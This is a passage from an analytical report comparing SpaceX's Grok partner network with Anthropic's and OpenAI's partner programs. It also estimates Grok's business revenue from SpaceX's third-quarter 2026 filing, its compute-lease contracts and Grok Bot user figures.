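Apollo shows how that might work. Its investment funds own or control companies in many industries. Apollo can't make their employees like Grok, but it can easily get SpaceX a meeting with the people who buy their software. It also has a motive to make these introductions that an ordinary consultant lacks, because its investors stand to lose a lot if SpaceX doesn't pay its rent, and each lasting Grok customer makes that rent a little safer. Some of the resulting sales might be favours between business partners. Those would still bring in revenue, but they'd be little evidence of whether a company without such ties would buy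 Grok. A company that took Grok as a favour could also easily drop it.

The partnerships with data companies offer a practical advantage. If Grok works well with Snowflake, a company that already keeps its records there has one less system to build and one less security review to complete. That may not be why it chooses Grok, but a missing connection could easily rule Grok out. Nvidia's name probably helps more by reassuring buyers. A manager recommending a newcomer's product to a cautious board can point out that the world's best-known chip company appears beside it on the launch page. Boards do take that into account, even when the two companies' main business together is hardware.

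Integrators have the most direct influence because clients ask them what to buy. A bank may well try the coding tool that NTT Data's engineers recommend, though the engineers will recommend a rival's tool if Grok gives them trouble. SpaceX's partners can therefore get clients to consider Grok, but it still has to outperform rival tools to be chosen.

Ashley Hickey, who appears to lead the program, may also bring relevant experience. Before joining Cursor, Hickey held partner-sales jobs at Cyera and Rubrik, which both sell data security, and has presumably been asked about data leaks many times.

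Phalanx may be the best example of a firm the network could help. It has clients who won't buy from Microsoft, Anthropic or Google, and it has already built the data lakes an AI would need. Those clients need an integrator who has learned how to install Grok and can explain where their data goes, not an endorsement from Bain or Nvidia.

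## Comparison with Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner programs

A firm like Phalanx could also train its engineers on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, or on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI opened their partner programs months before SpaceX did and have disclosed more about them.

### Anthropic's Claude Partner Network

Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network on 12 March 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). The program is for firms that help large companies move Claude beyond trials and into daily use. Anthropic committed an initial $100 million. CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push* reported that "a significant portion" would go directly to partners for uses including training and market development. Channel Dive reported that Anthropic also planned to expand its partner-facing operations fivefold by adding engineers and architects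 to work with partners' teams.

Anthropic's partner program is free to join. In *Join the Claude Partner Network*, Anthropic asks that applicants be registered businesses with at least ten employees, in a region it supports, that offer consulting, implementation or managed services. It directs companies that want to build a product on Claude to its API instead, so the program has no equivalent of SpaceX's Marketplace Partners.

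More than 40,000 firms had applied by early June, when Anthropic added tiers. In Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026), new members start as "Registered" and commit to getting ten people certified. The three tiers above that have these minimum requirements:

| Tier | Certified people | Customers with Claude in production | Public customer stories |
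|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 in the past 12 months | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across three or more regions | 15 |

A Global Premier firm also needs a joint business plan with named executive sponsors. CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives* lists different tier names: Elite, Premier, Select and Registered. Anthropic's own names are the safer guide for customers, especially as OpenAI also has an Elite tier.

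Anthropic counts certified staff toward a firm's tier only if they have used Claude in the past 90 days. It checks every firm's standing each quarter and publishes the results in a directory where customers can look up a firm's tier, certified staff, deployments and references. Firms can move up a tier on 1 January or 1 July, and also on 1 October in 2026, but they move down only on 31 December, after 90 days' notice.

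Bringing Anthropic new customers doesn't raise a firm's tier. Anthropic rewards that separately, through referral credit and "deal protection", which in this industry usually means that the first partner to find a customer keeps credit for the sale. A firm that sells Claude well but installs it badly will therefore probably stay in the lower tiers.

The certificates come from four exams, described in Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work*. One is for anyone who works on Claude projects, one is for developers, and two are for architects, who design whole systems. The testing company Pearson supervises the exams and checks candidates' identities. Anthropic presents the certificates as proof of skill rather than attendance. That distinction is fair, but a supervised exam can't show how well someone handles a client's old software.

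Anthropic reported 10,000 certified consultants in June and 36,000 in July. *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* (Millward, 2026) reported that by the end of August about 75,000 consultants at nearly 2,000 partner companies held some 85,000 certificates. Since 40,000 companies had applied by June, there was about one company with certified staff for every twenty applicants. Most of the applicants had apparently done little more than apply, or were still waiting.

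Much of the growth should come from a few large firms. Ten have promised about 200,000 certifications between them, including 50,000 at Accenture and 30,000 at PwC. Anthropic gives no deadline for most of these promises. Digital Applied noted that nobody had published an independent audit of Anthropic's June figures.

### OpenAI's alliances and partner network

OpenAI started with four of the world's largest consultancies. On 23 February it announced multi-year "Frontier Alliances" with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini. The firms would install Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents, at their clients. According to Fortune (2026), McKinsey and BCG mostly help a company's leaders decide where to use agents and how to reorganise around them, while Accenture and Capgemini do more of the technical work of connecting the agents to the company's data and systems.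 Each firm is building a team certified on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers work alongside them.

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, but it turned to consultancies to help it sell to large employers. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told CNBC it did so because the consultancies already had close relationships with the companies it wanted to reach. TechInformed, which relayed the interview, also reported that business customers brought in roughly 40% of revenue in January and that OpenAI's finance chief expected the share to approach 50% by the end of the year.

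OpenAI (2026) announced a much wider program, the OpenAI Partner Network, on 14 June and opened it in July. Colleen Kapase, who runs the program and previously ran Google Cloud's, told *CRN* that the $150 million OpenAI had committed would pay for training, joint marketing and part of the cost of deployments. *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI was also funding hackathons and proofs of concept (small trials of an idea), and that Kapase confirmed more money would follow in 2027.

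Partners can rise through three tiers: Select, Advanced and Elite. OpenAI judges them on sales, technical skill, deployments and "co-selling", in which the partner and OpenAI's salespeople pursue a customer together. Kapase explained the order in CRN's *OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead*. A firm first earns a specialisation in an area such as cybersecurity or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI then looks at how many sales the two are pursuing together and how many deployments the firm has done, and may eventually add customer satisfaction. Elite firms must also send people to OpenAI's headquarters for training led by its deployment engineers.

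Kapase called the tier requirements probably the highest she had ever seen, but OpenAI's announcement contains no numbers for them.

The meaning of OpenAI's best-known figure has also changed. In June the company aimed to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year, and Kapase spoke of certifying 300,000 individuals. In November Haranas reported that OpenAI was about to pass a goal of 300,000 badges. There are around 15 kinds of badge, and presumably one person can earn several. If each person earned five, 300,000 badges would mean 60,000 people. Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting both certificates and people.

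The network had about 2,500 partners by mid-November. One of them, the New York consultancy Eliza, said it had signed about 50 clients in 2026 and was working on another 100 with OpenAI. The head of another services firm, Tredence, told *CRN* that customers ask for OpenAI's models by name. Both firms have an interest in OpenAI's success, so their statements are not neutral. Still, neither Blahauvietz nor Yeh said that customers ask for Grok by name.

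OpenAI has also published some customer results. It credits work with OpenAI and its partners for an 80% cut in handling time for a service assistant at the retailer Target, a 16% rise in the value of bookings at Norwegian Cruise Line, and a 23% improvement in the rate at which users of Docplanner, a medical booking service, go on to schedule a visit. OpenAI picked these cases, and the percentages alone don't show what each company compared itself with or how much a partner contributed. But each result has a named customer and a figure, so a journalist could ask the customer about it.

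### When the vendor also does the installing

In May Anthropic launched a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone and the bank Goldman Sachs, according to the business site Enterprise DNA. The venture's engineers work inside client companies, the same service Anthropic's partners sell. Anthropic didn't mention the venture when it announced its partner tiers a month later.

OpenAI was also reportedly setting up a services company with investors, though its announcement of the network doesn't cover one. OpenAI has its own team of forward-deployed engineers and is piloting a "Forward Deployed Experts" program to train partners' staff to work the same way. Kapase wants those partners to operate "as an extension of our team".

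A vendor's deployment engineers can be a great help to a partner. Suppose a small integrator is setting up Claude to draft discharge letters for a group of hospitals, and the drafts keep leaving out one kind of medication. The integrator has never seen this fault, but the vendor's engineers may have seen it at three other hospitals, and they can ask the people who trained the model about it. Once they solve the problem, the vendor can teach the solution to every other partner. Some of this knowledge does reach partners, since Eliza's engineers attended a deployment boot camp at OpenAI in November.

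Suppose the letters work well and the hospitals want ten more projects. By then the hospitals have met the vendor's engineers and liked them, and nobody knows the model better, so they might reasonably hire those engineers directly. The integrator that spent six months winning the hospitals' trust would then lose the most profitable part of the work.

The vendor can also charge less, because it earns money from the model in any case and could run its engineering team at a loss. Investors can make it harder for partners to compete. Blackstone owns many companies, and if it steers them to the joint venture, other partners may never get to bid for the work. Apollo could similarly bring customers to SpaceX, but Anthropic and Blackstone have a company set up for the purpose.

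Neither vendor would gain from driving its partners away. Dresser's other reason for using consultancies was that no single company could handle the demand for business AI. A vendor with a few hundred engineers does best by taking the hardest or most prominent projects and leaving the rest to partners. Partners need rules on who gets which projects and whether the vendor's own engineers may see the sales that partners have registered with it. Anthropic's deal protection might cover this, but its announcement doesn't make clear whether the protection applies against Anthropic's own venture.

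SpaceX hasn't announced a services company. For now, that makes it less of a threat to its partners, since a Transformation Partner can expect to keep the whole engineering fee, but it may also leave them with fewer experts to call when something goes wrong. SpaceX hasn't promised to stay out of services, and it would have an obvious reason to start offering them if Grok sold well.

### The three programs side by side

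"Undisclosed" in this table means that neither the vendor's announcements nor press coverage of its program includes the information. The vendor may still share it with partners under contract.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2026 | 22 October | 12 March; tiers added 3 June | Alliances 23 February; network announced 14 June, open in July |
| Money committed | Undisclosed | $100 million | $150 million, with more to come in 2027 |
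| Members | More than 130 in early access | More than 40,000 applicants by June; nearly 2,000 firms with certified staff by late August | About 2,500 by mid-November |
| Kinds of partner | Consultants, integrators and services firms; plugin makers | Consulting, implementation and managed-services firms | Consultants, integrators, technology and data firms |
| Tiers | Three in each group; names undisclosed | Registered, then Select, Preferred and Global Premier | Select, Advanced and Elite |
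| Criteria for tiers | Experience and customer success for Transformation Partners; undisclosed for Marketplace Partners; thresholds undisclosed | Certified people, customers in production and public stories, all with published thresholds | Specialisations, sales, co-selling and deployments; thresholds undisclosed |
| Certification of people | Accreditation for forward-deployed engineers; number accredited undisclosed | Four supervised exams; about 75,000 certified people by late August | About 15 badges; roughly 300,000 earned by November; number of people undisclosed |
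| Marketplace | Plugin marketplace in Grok Build; its link to the network undisclosed | Undisclosed for this program | Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces; undisclosed for the network itself |
| Vendor's own services arm | Undisclosed | Reported venture with Blackstone and Goldman Sachs | Own forward-deployed engineers; a services company reported |

The figures in the members row are not directly comparable. SpaceX counted firms that had taken part before its network opened, OpenAI counted partners four months after its network opened, and Anthropic's larger number includes every firm that applied. In June OpenAI described its first members only as a "select group", so SpaceX's 130 may be a good start. A fairer comparison will be possible around February 2027, when SpaceX's network is four months old, if SpaceX publishes a new count.

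Divided evenly, OpenAI's $150 million would come to $60,000 for each of its 2,500 partners, and Anthropic's $100 million to about $50,000 for each firm with certified staff. Neither company will divide the money evenly, and neither has said how much it has spent so far. But $60,000 would pay for nearly a third of the fictional $192,000 project at the plumbing distributor, which might be enough to persuade a hesitant customer to try it. SpaceX may offer similar help privately, but if it doesn't, a partner with a hesitant customer has a good reason to suggest OpenAI.

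A pledge is an amount the vendor is willing to spend and a certificate is a cost to the partner, so the totals of both could be high even if customers' projects fail. Anthropic's tier requirements are the only figures in the table that depend on what customers do, because a firm needs customers who use Claude and are willing to be quoted about it.

The marketplace row reflects different ways of selling. SpaceX treats plugin makers as partners and gives them their own tiers. OpenAI sells partly through other companies' marketplaces. Its models and Codex are available on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to CRN's *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know*, and Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Channel Chief*, links to an account of OpenAI's plans for the Oracle and Google Cloud marketplaces. A company that already has a contract with Amazon can add OpenAI's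 models to it without approving a new supplier.

### What a firm with 20 engineers would need

The thresholds matter most to small firms, such as a hypothetical integrator with 20 engineers and ten other employees that wants to join one of the three programs in January 2027.

Anthropic would probably admit the firm, because it has more than ten employees and sells services. As a Registered member, the firm would commit to certifying ten people. If ten engineers each spend a 40-hour week preparing, and the firm normally bills them at $200 an hour, it gives up $80,000 in fees, on top of any exam costs.

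To reach Select, the firm then needs two customers with Claude in production, one of whom must agree to a public story. A team of this size could feasibly complete two projects in six months. If both customers are live by June, the firm can move up on 1 July, but if the second goes live on 10 July, it has to wait until January 2028. The firm would also be wise to certify a few more than ten people, because otherwise one resignation would leave it short at the next annual review.

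The firm can't reach Preferred at its present size. That tier needs 100 certified people, and the firm would have only 30 even if every employee passed the exam. Because the requirements are head counts, size matters a good deal in practice, although Anthropic says that "size doesn't lower the bar or raise the tier" and every firm does face the same numbers. A superb small firm with 20 successful deployments would share the Select tier with a mediocre one that has two, though a careful customer could see the difference in the directory.

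OpenAI's program is harder to plan for. To enroll, a firm describes its capabilities, technical expertise and customer experience. The imaginary firm would then work toward a specialisation, perhaps in Codex, and look for customers to pursue with OpenAI's salespeople. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many customers it would need. Kapase has said there is room for small firms, but the examples in CRN's *OpenAI’s New Partner Network* have 100 to 150 people. A firm of 30 might wonder whether OpenAI's salespeople would respond to it, though 100 people isn't a stated minimum.

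Eliza, a partner in the middle tier, Advanced, has roughly 500 badges. The imaginary firm would have 300 if all its engineers earned all 15. It might need far fewer than 500 to qualify for Advanced, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number required. For Elite, the firm would also have to send engineers to OpenAI's headquarters and do without them while they were away.

With SpaceX, the firm could apply through the website and ask to put its engineers through the accreditation program, but it would be guessing about the cost, the exam and the number of customers it needs. It might stand out more than it would at Anthropic, where 20 accredited engineers would be a tiny share of the total. Only a little over 30 organisations had engineers trained on SpaceX's products in October, so having 20 accredited engineers could make the firm one of the more experienced Grok installers anywhere.

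A firm this small probably can't do all three properly. Kapase pointed out that OpenAI releases a major model about every six weeks, so what an engineer learns in January is out of date well before December. Keeping 20 people current on even one vendor's products takes a lot of unpaid study.

### Partners in more than one program

Large firms can join several programs, and at least two of SpaceX's twelve identified partners have. Bain is also an OpenAI partner. In *OpenAI Seeks 'Both Large And Small' Partners* (Haranas, 2026), Kapase named it among the advisory firms that "are getting deep with us." EPAM also belongs to Anthropic's network.

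CRN reported that about 1,600 EPAM staff held Anthropic certificates and that more than 20,000 had taken Anthropic's training. Anthropic expects EPAM to reach more than 10,000 certified architects, including 250 specialised forward-deployed engineers. EPAM may also have trained hundreds of people on Grok, but neither it nor SpaceX has published a number. EPAM has visibly invested far more in Claude than in Grok, which is relevant to clients who ask it to choose between them.

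This kind of overlap is normal among consultancies. Quinn noted in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four firms in OpenAI's Frontier Alliances had earlier deals with its rivals. Accenture and Capgemini have since promised Anthropic 70,000 certifications between them.

The products overlap too. In October, Musk said that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno, because it should use whatever was likely to give the best outcome (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). A company could therefore hire a SpaceX partner to install Grok Bot and have some of the work done by Claude, which is made by a competitor that also rents SpaceX's data centers. An integrator who understands both Grok and Claude would be useful to that company.

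A consultant's membership in several programs is a mildly good sign for a customer who wants neutral advice, because the consultant can compare the products and keep the job whichever of them the customer picks. But a firm can belong to three programs and still strongly favor one.

Tiers can create such a bias even in an honest firm. A consultancy with 100 people certified on Claude, three public stories and 14 customers using Claude would need only one more Claude customer to reach Preferred. If Grok would serve the next client equally well, the consultancy would still have a reason to recommend Claude that is unrelated to the client's needs. OpenAI's emphasis on co-selling could have a similar effect, since a firm that keeps sending customers elsewhere won't have many sales to pursue with OpenAI. SpaceX's tiers might too, since they also take customer metrics into account.

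Some firms deal with the problem by being open about their loyalties. Eliza works only with OpenAI. In *Going ‘All In’ On OpenAI* (Haranas, 2026), its chief executive, Stephen Garden, says that switching between models is relatively easy today but that partners will eventually settle on one provider, as Garden saw happen with cloud companies. Eliza's business depends on this forecast, so Garden has an interest in promoting it. Garden also thought Eliza was probably the only partner in the world to have declared such a commitment, so most partners evidently aren't convinced yet.

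Innovative Solutions, a services firm that was considering OpenAI's network in July, takes nearly the opposite position. Its chief executive, Justin Copie, told CRN that the firm was "model-agnostic" and chose whichever model suited a task. He also said it was "all in" on Amazon's cloud. The firm may well give neutral advice about models, but probably not about whether to use Amazon's cloud.

A customer can check a consultant for bias by asking how many of its people have trained on each product, how many clients still use each one, and whether any vendor pays it a referral fee or subsidises the project. The customer can also ask whether the consultant would run the same trial on two models, using the customer's own documents, before recommending either. Anthropic's directory lets the customer verify some of the answers about Claude, but for Grok the customer has to take the consultant's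 word or ask SpaceX.

Skill sometimes matters more than neutrality. A company that has already chosen Grok because its programmers like it needs somebody who has installed Grok before, not an impartial comparison of vendors. A specialist with strong ties to SpaceX may be the best person for the job.

### The case for each approach

SpaceX copied much of the standard design. All three programs have three main tiers, train outside engineers and depend on consultants to reach large companies. SpaceX opened its network more than seven months after Anthropic's and four months after OpenAI announced its own. According to 凤凰网, people had long considered SpaceX far behind both companies in AI, so it had to persuade consultants to learn a third product when many had just finished studying the first two.

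Launching third has some advantages for SpaceX. It could see which parts of its rivals' programs attracted partners, and it could recruit firms that already knew how to deploy agents for clients. If Yeh is right that the market for ChatGPT services is saturated, a consultant may also earn more as one of a hundred Grok specialists than as one of 2,500 OpenAI partners. That works only if enough customers want Grok to keep those specialists busy.

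Anthropic's approach is the best of the three for customers. They can see what a tier means from the published thresholds and check a consultant's record in the directory before the first meeting. Partners also know what they must do and when they will hear the result. The main drawback is that firms tend to aim at whatever the vendor counts. A giant consultancy can produce ten thousand certificates more easily than it can produce that many good engineers, and a firm will ask its happiest customers for the public stories. Fixed thresholds also favour big firms over small ones that do excellent work.

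OpenAI's approach may bring in business faster. OpenAI funds trials and deployments, and its salespeople work on deals with partners, so a firm can start earning before it has built a long record. Vaguer criteria let OpenAI change what it rewards as its products change, which helps when a new model comes out every six weeks. But customers have to trust OpenAI's judgement of its own partners. Because sales count toward a firm's tier, a high tier could partly reflect how much the firm has sold.

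SpaceX gives plugin makers their own tiers, which makes sense for a company whose agent has to work inside other companies' software. Anthropic's program offers plugin makers nothing comparable. SpaceX's accreditation focuses on engineers who work on site, and a few hundred of them might do more for Grok than many thousands of people with an introductory certificate.

It may also have been too early for SpaceX to publish thresholds. The company merged Cursor into Grok Build about five weeks after the network opened, so any rule about "Cursor deployments" would soon have needed rewriting. Anthropic took nearly three months to add tiers to its network. SpaceX's network is six weeks old, and on the same schedule its detailed requirements would appear in mid-January.

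## What SpaceX's accounts show about demand for Grok

SpaceX keeps most of its partner terms private, but as a listed company it has to publish its revenue every quarter. Revenue is better evidence of demand than the number of partners because it shows that customers paid. But SpaceX reports Grok's revenue together with that of several larger businesses, so outsiders can only estimate it by subtracting the other businesses' revenue.

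The latest accounts are in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), an unaudited report on the three months to 30 September. SpaceX filed it on 22 October, the day it opened the network. The figures therefore exclude partners' sales since then, though they may include a few from the early-access phase.

### The third-quarter results

The Super Intelligence segment had revenue of $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier. It made an operating profit of $431 million, compared with a loss of $1.722 billion in the same quarter of 2025. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX also spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure, 84% of the company's total capital spending.

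Some press accounts of these results are confusing. Gerut (2026) wrote in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue had nearly tripled. That is true compared with the previous quarter's $2.56 billion, but revenue grew more than ninefold from a year earlier. Gerut also gave the whole company's net loss a year earlier as $5.5 billion. The loss was $1.1 billion, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*. The $5.5 billion figure is the difference between that loss and this year's $4.4 billion profit.

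A business can spend $16.4 billion in three months and still report a profit because accountants spread the price of a long-lasting machine over the years it is in use. This is called depreciation. A $50,000 chip with a useful life of five years adds $2,500 to costs each quarter, starting when it goes into service. The money SpaceX puts into an unfinished data center therefore barely affects its operating profit.

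If everything SpaceX bought for AI in the third quarter lasted five years, depreciation on those purchases would add about $820 million to the segment's quarterly costs, nearly twice its profit. The real addition is probably smaller, because buildings and power equipment last longer than chips. But SpaceX had also spent $15.83 billion on AI in the second quarter, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and that spending will add depreciation too. The segment's revenue has to keep growing fast for it to stay profitable.

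SpaceX can afford this spending for now. It held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, about twice as much as at the end of 2025. But like the Apollo lease, the spending isn't evidence of demand for Grok.

### Taking out advertising and Cursor

According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), the filing divides the segment's revenue into $538 million from advertising and $7.022 billion from "solutions and infrastructure". The second category covers compute leases, Grok, Cursor and subscriptions to X.

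Cursor's reported share of that is $608 million. A buyer normally counts an acquired company's revenue only from the day it takes over, and SpaceX owned Cursor for the last seven weeks of the quarter. If the $608 million covers only those weeks, Cursor was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $4.6 billion a year, which would make it a very successful product.

How much of Cursor's revenue reflects demand for Grok is debatable. The network's partners sell Cursor, so any estimate of their market should include it. But Cursor's customers can use other companies' models, so leaving it out gives a cleaner estimate of Grok's revenue, though that estimate misses programmers who choose Grok in Cursor.

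Without advertising and Cursor, about $6.41 billion remains. Most of that is rent.

### The compute contracts

SpaceX's largest customer supplied about $5.03 billion, or 34.5%, of the company's $14.575 billion total revenue. The filing calls it only "Customer B" and describes it as a buyer of computing power from the Super Intelligence segment. Bloomberg, citing one person familiar with the matter, identified it as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

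Customer B is very likely Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that Customer B paid an average of about $1.68 billion a month. That average falls between Anthropic's monthly rate in June and the higher rate it expects to pay from December, as one would expect while SpaceX is still delivering capacity. The estimate of Grok's revenue doesn't depend on who Customer B is, because its payments were for renting computers.

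| Customer | Payments | Length | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion a month | Through May 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, after the first three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | About $3.1 billion a month at full capacity; up to $120.5 billion in total | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
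| Google | About $920 million a month | Probably about three years | Probably 90 days' notice |
| Reflection AI | $150 million a month; about $6.3 billion in total | Through 2029 | Probably 90 days' notice |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences from SpaceX's description of its contracts in general. In its third-quarter filing, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX describes them as "typically three years and terminable by either party upon 90 days' notice". SpaceX said in an earlier filing that the right to terminate begins only after an initial period, generally "a number of months", during which it brings the capacity online.

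Under the June terms of its contract with SpaceX, Anthropic was renting about 325,000 Nvidia processors and would have paid between $43.75 billion and $46.25 billion through May 2029. By late October, when Anthropic filed for its own share offering, the maximum had grown to $120.5 billion. The two companies had also agreed on a longer initial period in which neither could leave the contract.

That period will end soon. Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Even at the full $3.1 billion a month, its payments from December through May would total $18.6 billion, less than a sixth of the maximum. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, reported that the revised filing of 2 November kept the same notice dates, and that Anthropic could end the SpaceX leases before the replacement capacity arrives. That possible gap gives Anthropic a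 reason to stay at least a little longer than it has to.

SpaceX has played down the risk of losing Anthropic. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the contracts' short term. In June the company told the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, that it could easily move the computing capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to argue this, since a company has to file any contract on which its business substantially depends, and it didn't want to file the Anthropic contracts. But the claim was plausible, because AI companies were short of chips that year.

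The large totals in such contracts are therefore closer to the most that customers might pay than to what they have committed to pay. ICT Business reported that SpaceX had signed $14.1 billion in cloud contracts as of the second quarter, though Anthropic's June terms alone could have brought in three times as much. The $14.1 billion presumably covers only the payments that customers couldn't cancel.

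### What remains for Grok

Subtracting the leases from the remaining revenue gives a ceiling for Grok.

| Step | Amount | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Segment revenue | | $7.560 billion |
| Less advertising | $0.538 billion | $7.022 billion |
| Less Cursor | $0.608 billion | $6.414 billion |
| Less Customer B | $5.028 billion | $1.386 billion |
| Less Reflection AI, if it paid the full rate all quarter | $0.450 billion | $0.936 billion |
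| Less Google | Unknown | Unknown |

Excluding Cursor, Grok earned at most about $1.39 billion in the quarter, which is what remains after Customer B's payments. Grok almost certainly earned less, because that amount also includes revenue from the other compute customers and X's subscriptions. If the Cursor figure is wrong, Cursor and Grok together earned at most $1.99 billion.

Reflection AI's contract lowers the estimate further. At $150 million a month, $6.3 billion covers 42 payments, the number of months from July 2026 to the end of 2029. Reflection therefore probably started paying in July and owed $450 million for the quarter. It may have paid less, because SpaceX can charge a reduced fee while it is still delivering capacity, as it did for Anthropic in May and June.

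Google's payments for the quarter are harder to estimate because Stanciuc gives the monthly rate but no start date. Three full months would total $2.76 billion, twice what remains after subtracting Customer B, so Google can't have paid the full rate all quarter. 杨 (2026), in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*, reports that only two customers each supplied more than 10% of SpaceX's revenue. The one other than Customer B supplied 16.6% and was probably several government agencies counted together. If so, Google paid less than $1.46 billion, but this doesn't lower the limit already set by subtracting Customer B.

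If Reflection paid in full, one month at Google's full rate would leave only $16 million for Grok, X subscriptions and everything else, which is far too little for products with so many subscribers. So Google was most likely paying a reduced rate in the third quarter, or hadn't started paying.

Second-quarter figures provide another way to estimate Grok's revenue. SiliconANGLE reported that cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion in revenue that quarter. Nearly all of the cloud revenue came from Customer B, which The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) put at 19.5% of the company's revenue, or about $1.5 billion. The segment's other businesses brought in about $960 million. If advertising revenue was roughly the same as in the third quarter, Grok, X subscriptions and the remaining items together brought in about $420 million.

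Grok Bot didn't exist in the second quarter, so the third-quarter figure should be somewhat higher. A reasonable guess is $400 million to $900 million, or 5% to 12% of the segment's revenue. The figure would be near the low end if Grok and X subscriptions hardly grew, and near the high end if Google paid almost nothing.

Even this range covers more than what businesses spend on Grok. It includes revenue from X subscribers who pay for a check mark and never open Grok, from people who use Grok at home, and from government customers. Based on the published figures, the business share could be a tenth or a half, and there is no minimum. EconoTimes noted that the filing doesn't break out the segment's revenue from outside the technology industry, a figure that would have been a useful clue.

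SpaceX attributed the segment's growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and greater adoption of Grok. Revenue rose by about $6.75 billion in a year. Customer B's payments equal about three quarters of that rise, and Cursor accounts for another 9%. The remaining $1.1 billion or so includes Grok, Reflection, Google and any growth in advertising. So adoption of Grok probably increased, as SpaceX says, but it can explain only a small part of the rise in revenue.

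The segment's headline revenue will be no better a measure of demand for Grok in the coming months. Once Anthropic has paid $3.1 billion a month for a full quarter, its quarterly payments will be about $4.3 billion more than Customer B paid in the third quarter. The segment could therefore grow by more than half without any new Grok customers. If Anthropic left in the spring, revenue could fall sharply even if Grok was doing well.

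### Grok Bot's 800,000 users

SpaceX gave a more direct sign of demand on its 20 October earnings call. According to Osmonbekov, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell told analysts that Grok Bot, the company's office agent, had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month. That was double September's number. Shotwell called businesses "the fastest-growing category" of users and said they use Grok for IT, sales, marketing and engineering.

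Some summaries of the call described these people as 800,000 "enterprise users", which is a much stronger claim. A freelance designer who pays for a plan and has a Bot chase unpaid invoices is a paid user but not an enterprise. Osmonbekov's account lists businesses only as one category within the total, without a separate figure.

The fastest-growing category can still be small. If Grok Bot had 20,000 business users and 380,000 other users in September, and 60,000 and 740,000 in October, the total would have doubled and business use would have tripled, but business users would still make up only 7.5% of the total. They could also be the majority. The figure counts users rather than companies, so one employer with 5,000 staff on Grok Bot could add as much to it as a thousand firms with five users each.

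It also isn't clear who counts as a paid weekly user. Presumably it means anyone on a paid plan who used a Bot at least once that week. That would include someone who subscribed to Cursor last year to write software and tried Grok Bot once because the plan now included it. SpaceX widened access several times after the August launch, so some of the doubling may come from existing subscribers whose plans added Grok Bot.

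Still, 800,000 is a lot of people for a paid product two months old. Musk said on the call that users' weekly usage was rising. If that's right, it's a better sign than the user count, because people who try an agent out of curiosity tend to use it less after the first week. Figures on how many users stay would settle the matter, but SpaceX hasn't published any.

### Why the user count can't be turned into revenue

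At launch, Grok Bot cost at least $120 a month. If 800,000 users each paid $120, the total would be $96 million a month, or about $1.15 billion a year.

This revenue estimate is unreliable, partly because the entry price has fallen. If everyone were on a $30 plan, the same calculation would give $24 million a month. Some customers pay more than $120, because the most expensive plan costs $200 and SpaceX has charged for use beyond a plan's allowance, but large customers usually negotiate discounts. The weekly count also excludes subscribers who pay every month but don't open the product every week.

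Because the products are bundled, a programmer who already paid for Cursor and now also uses a Bot may bring SpaceX no extra money. SpaceX would have to decide how much of that subscription to credit to Cursor, Grok, Grok Bot or X. Any such division is partly arbitrary, so even SpaceX may not have one correct figure for Grok Bot's revenue.

Shotwell's figure of 800,000 users is also from October, after the third quarter ended on 30 September. The September figure was about 400,000. Even if all of those users had paid $120 that month, the total would have been $48 million, well under 1% of the segment's quarterly revenue. Any payments from the October users will appear in SpaceX's next quarterly results, along with the first sales through the open partner network.

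### Demand below cost

Fast user growth is weaker evidence of demand if SpaceX loses money on those users. On 1 November an X user asked Musk to reset a Grok Bot allowance that had run out four days early. Musk replied that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue". He wrote "was", so SpaceX may already have tightened the allowances to reduce the cost.

Agents are expensive to run because each request requires running the model many times. A chatbot might answer a question about an overdue invoice with one paragraph, while an agent opens the accounting program, finds the invoice, checks the bank record, reads the earlier emails and drafts a new one, with the model running again at each step. On a fixed-price plan, the customers who use the Bot most cost SpaceX the most, and Osmonbekov points out that they don't necessarily pay more.

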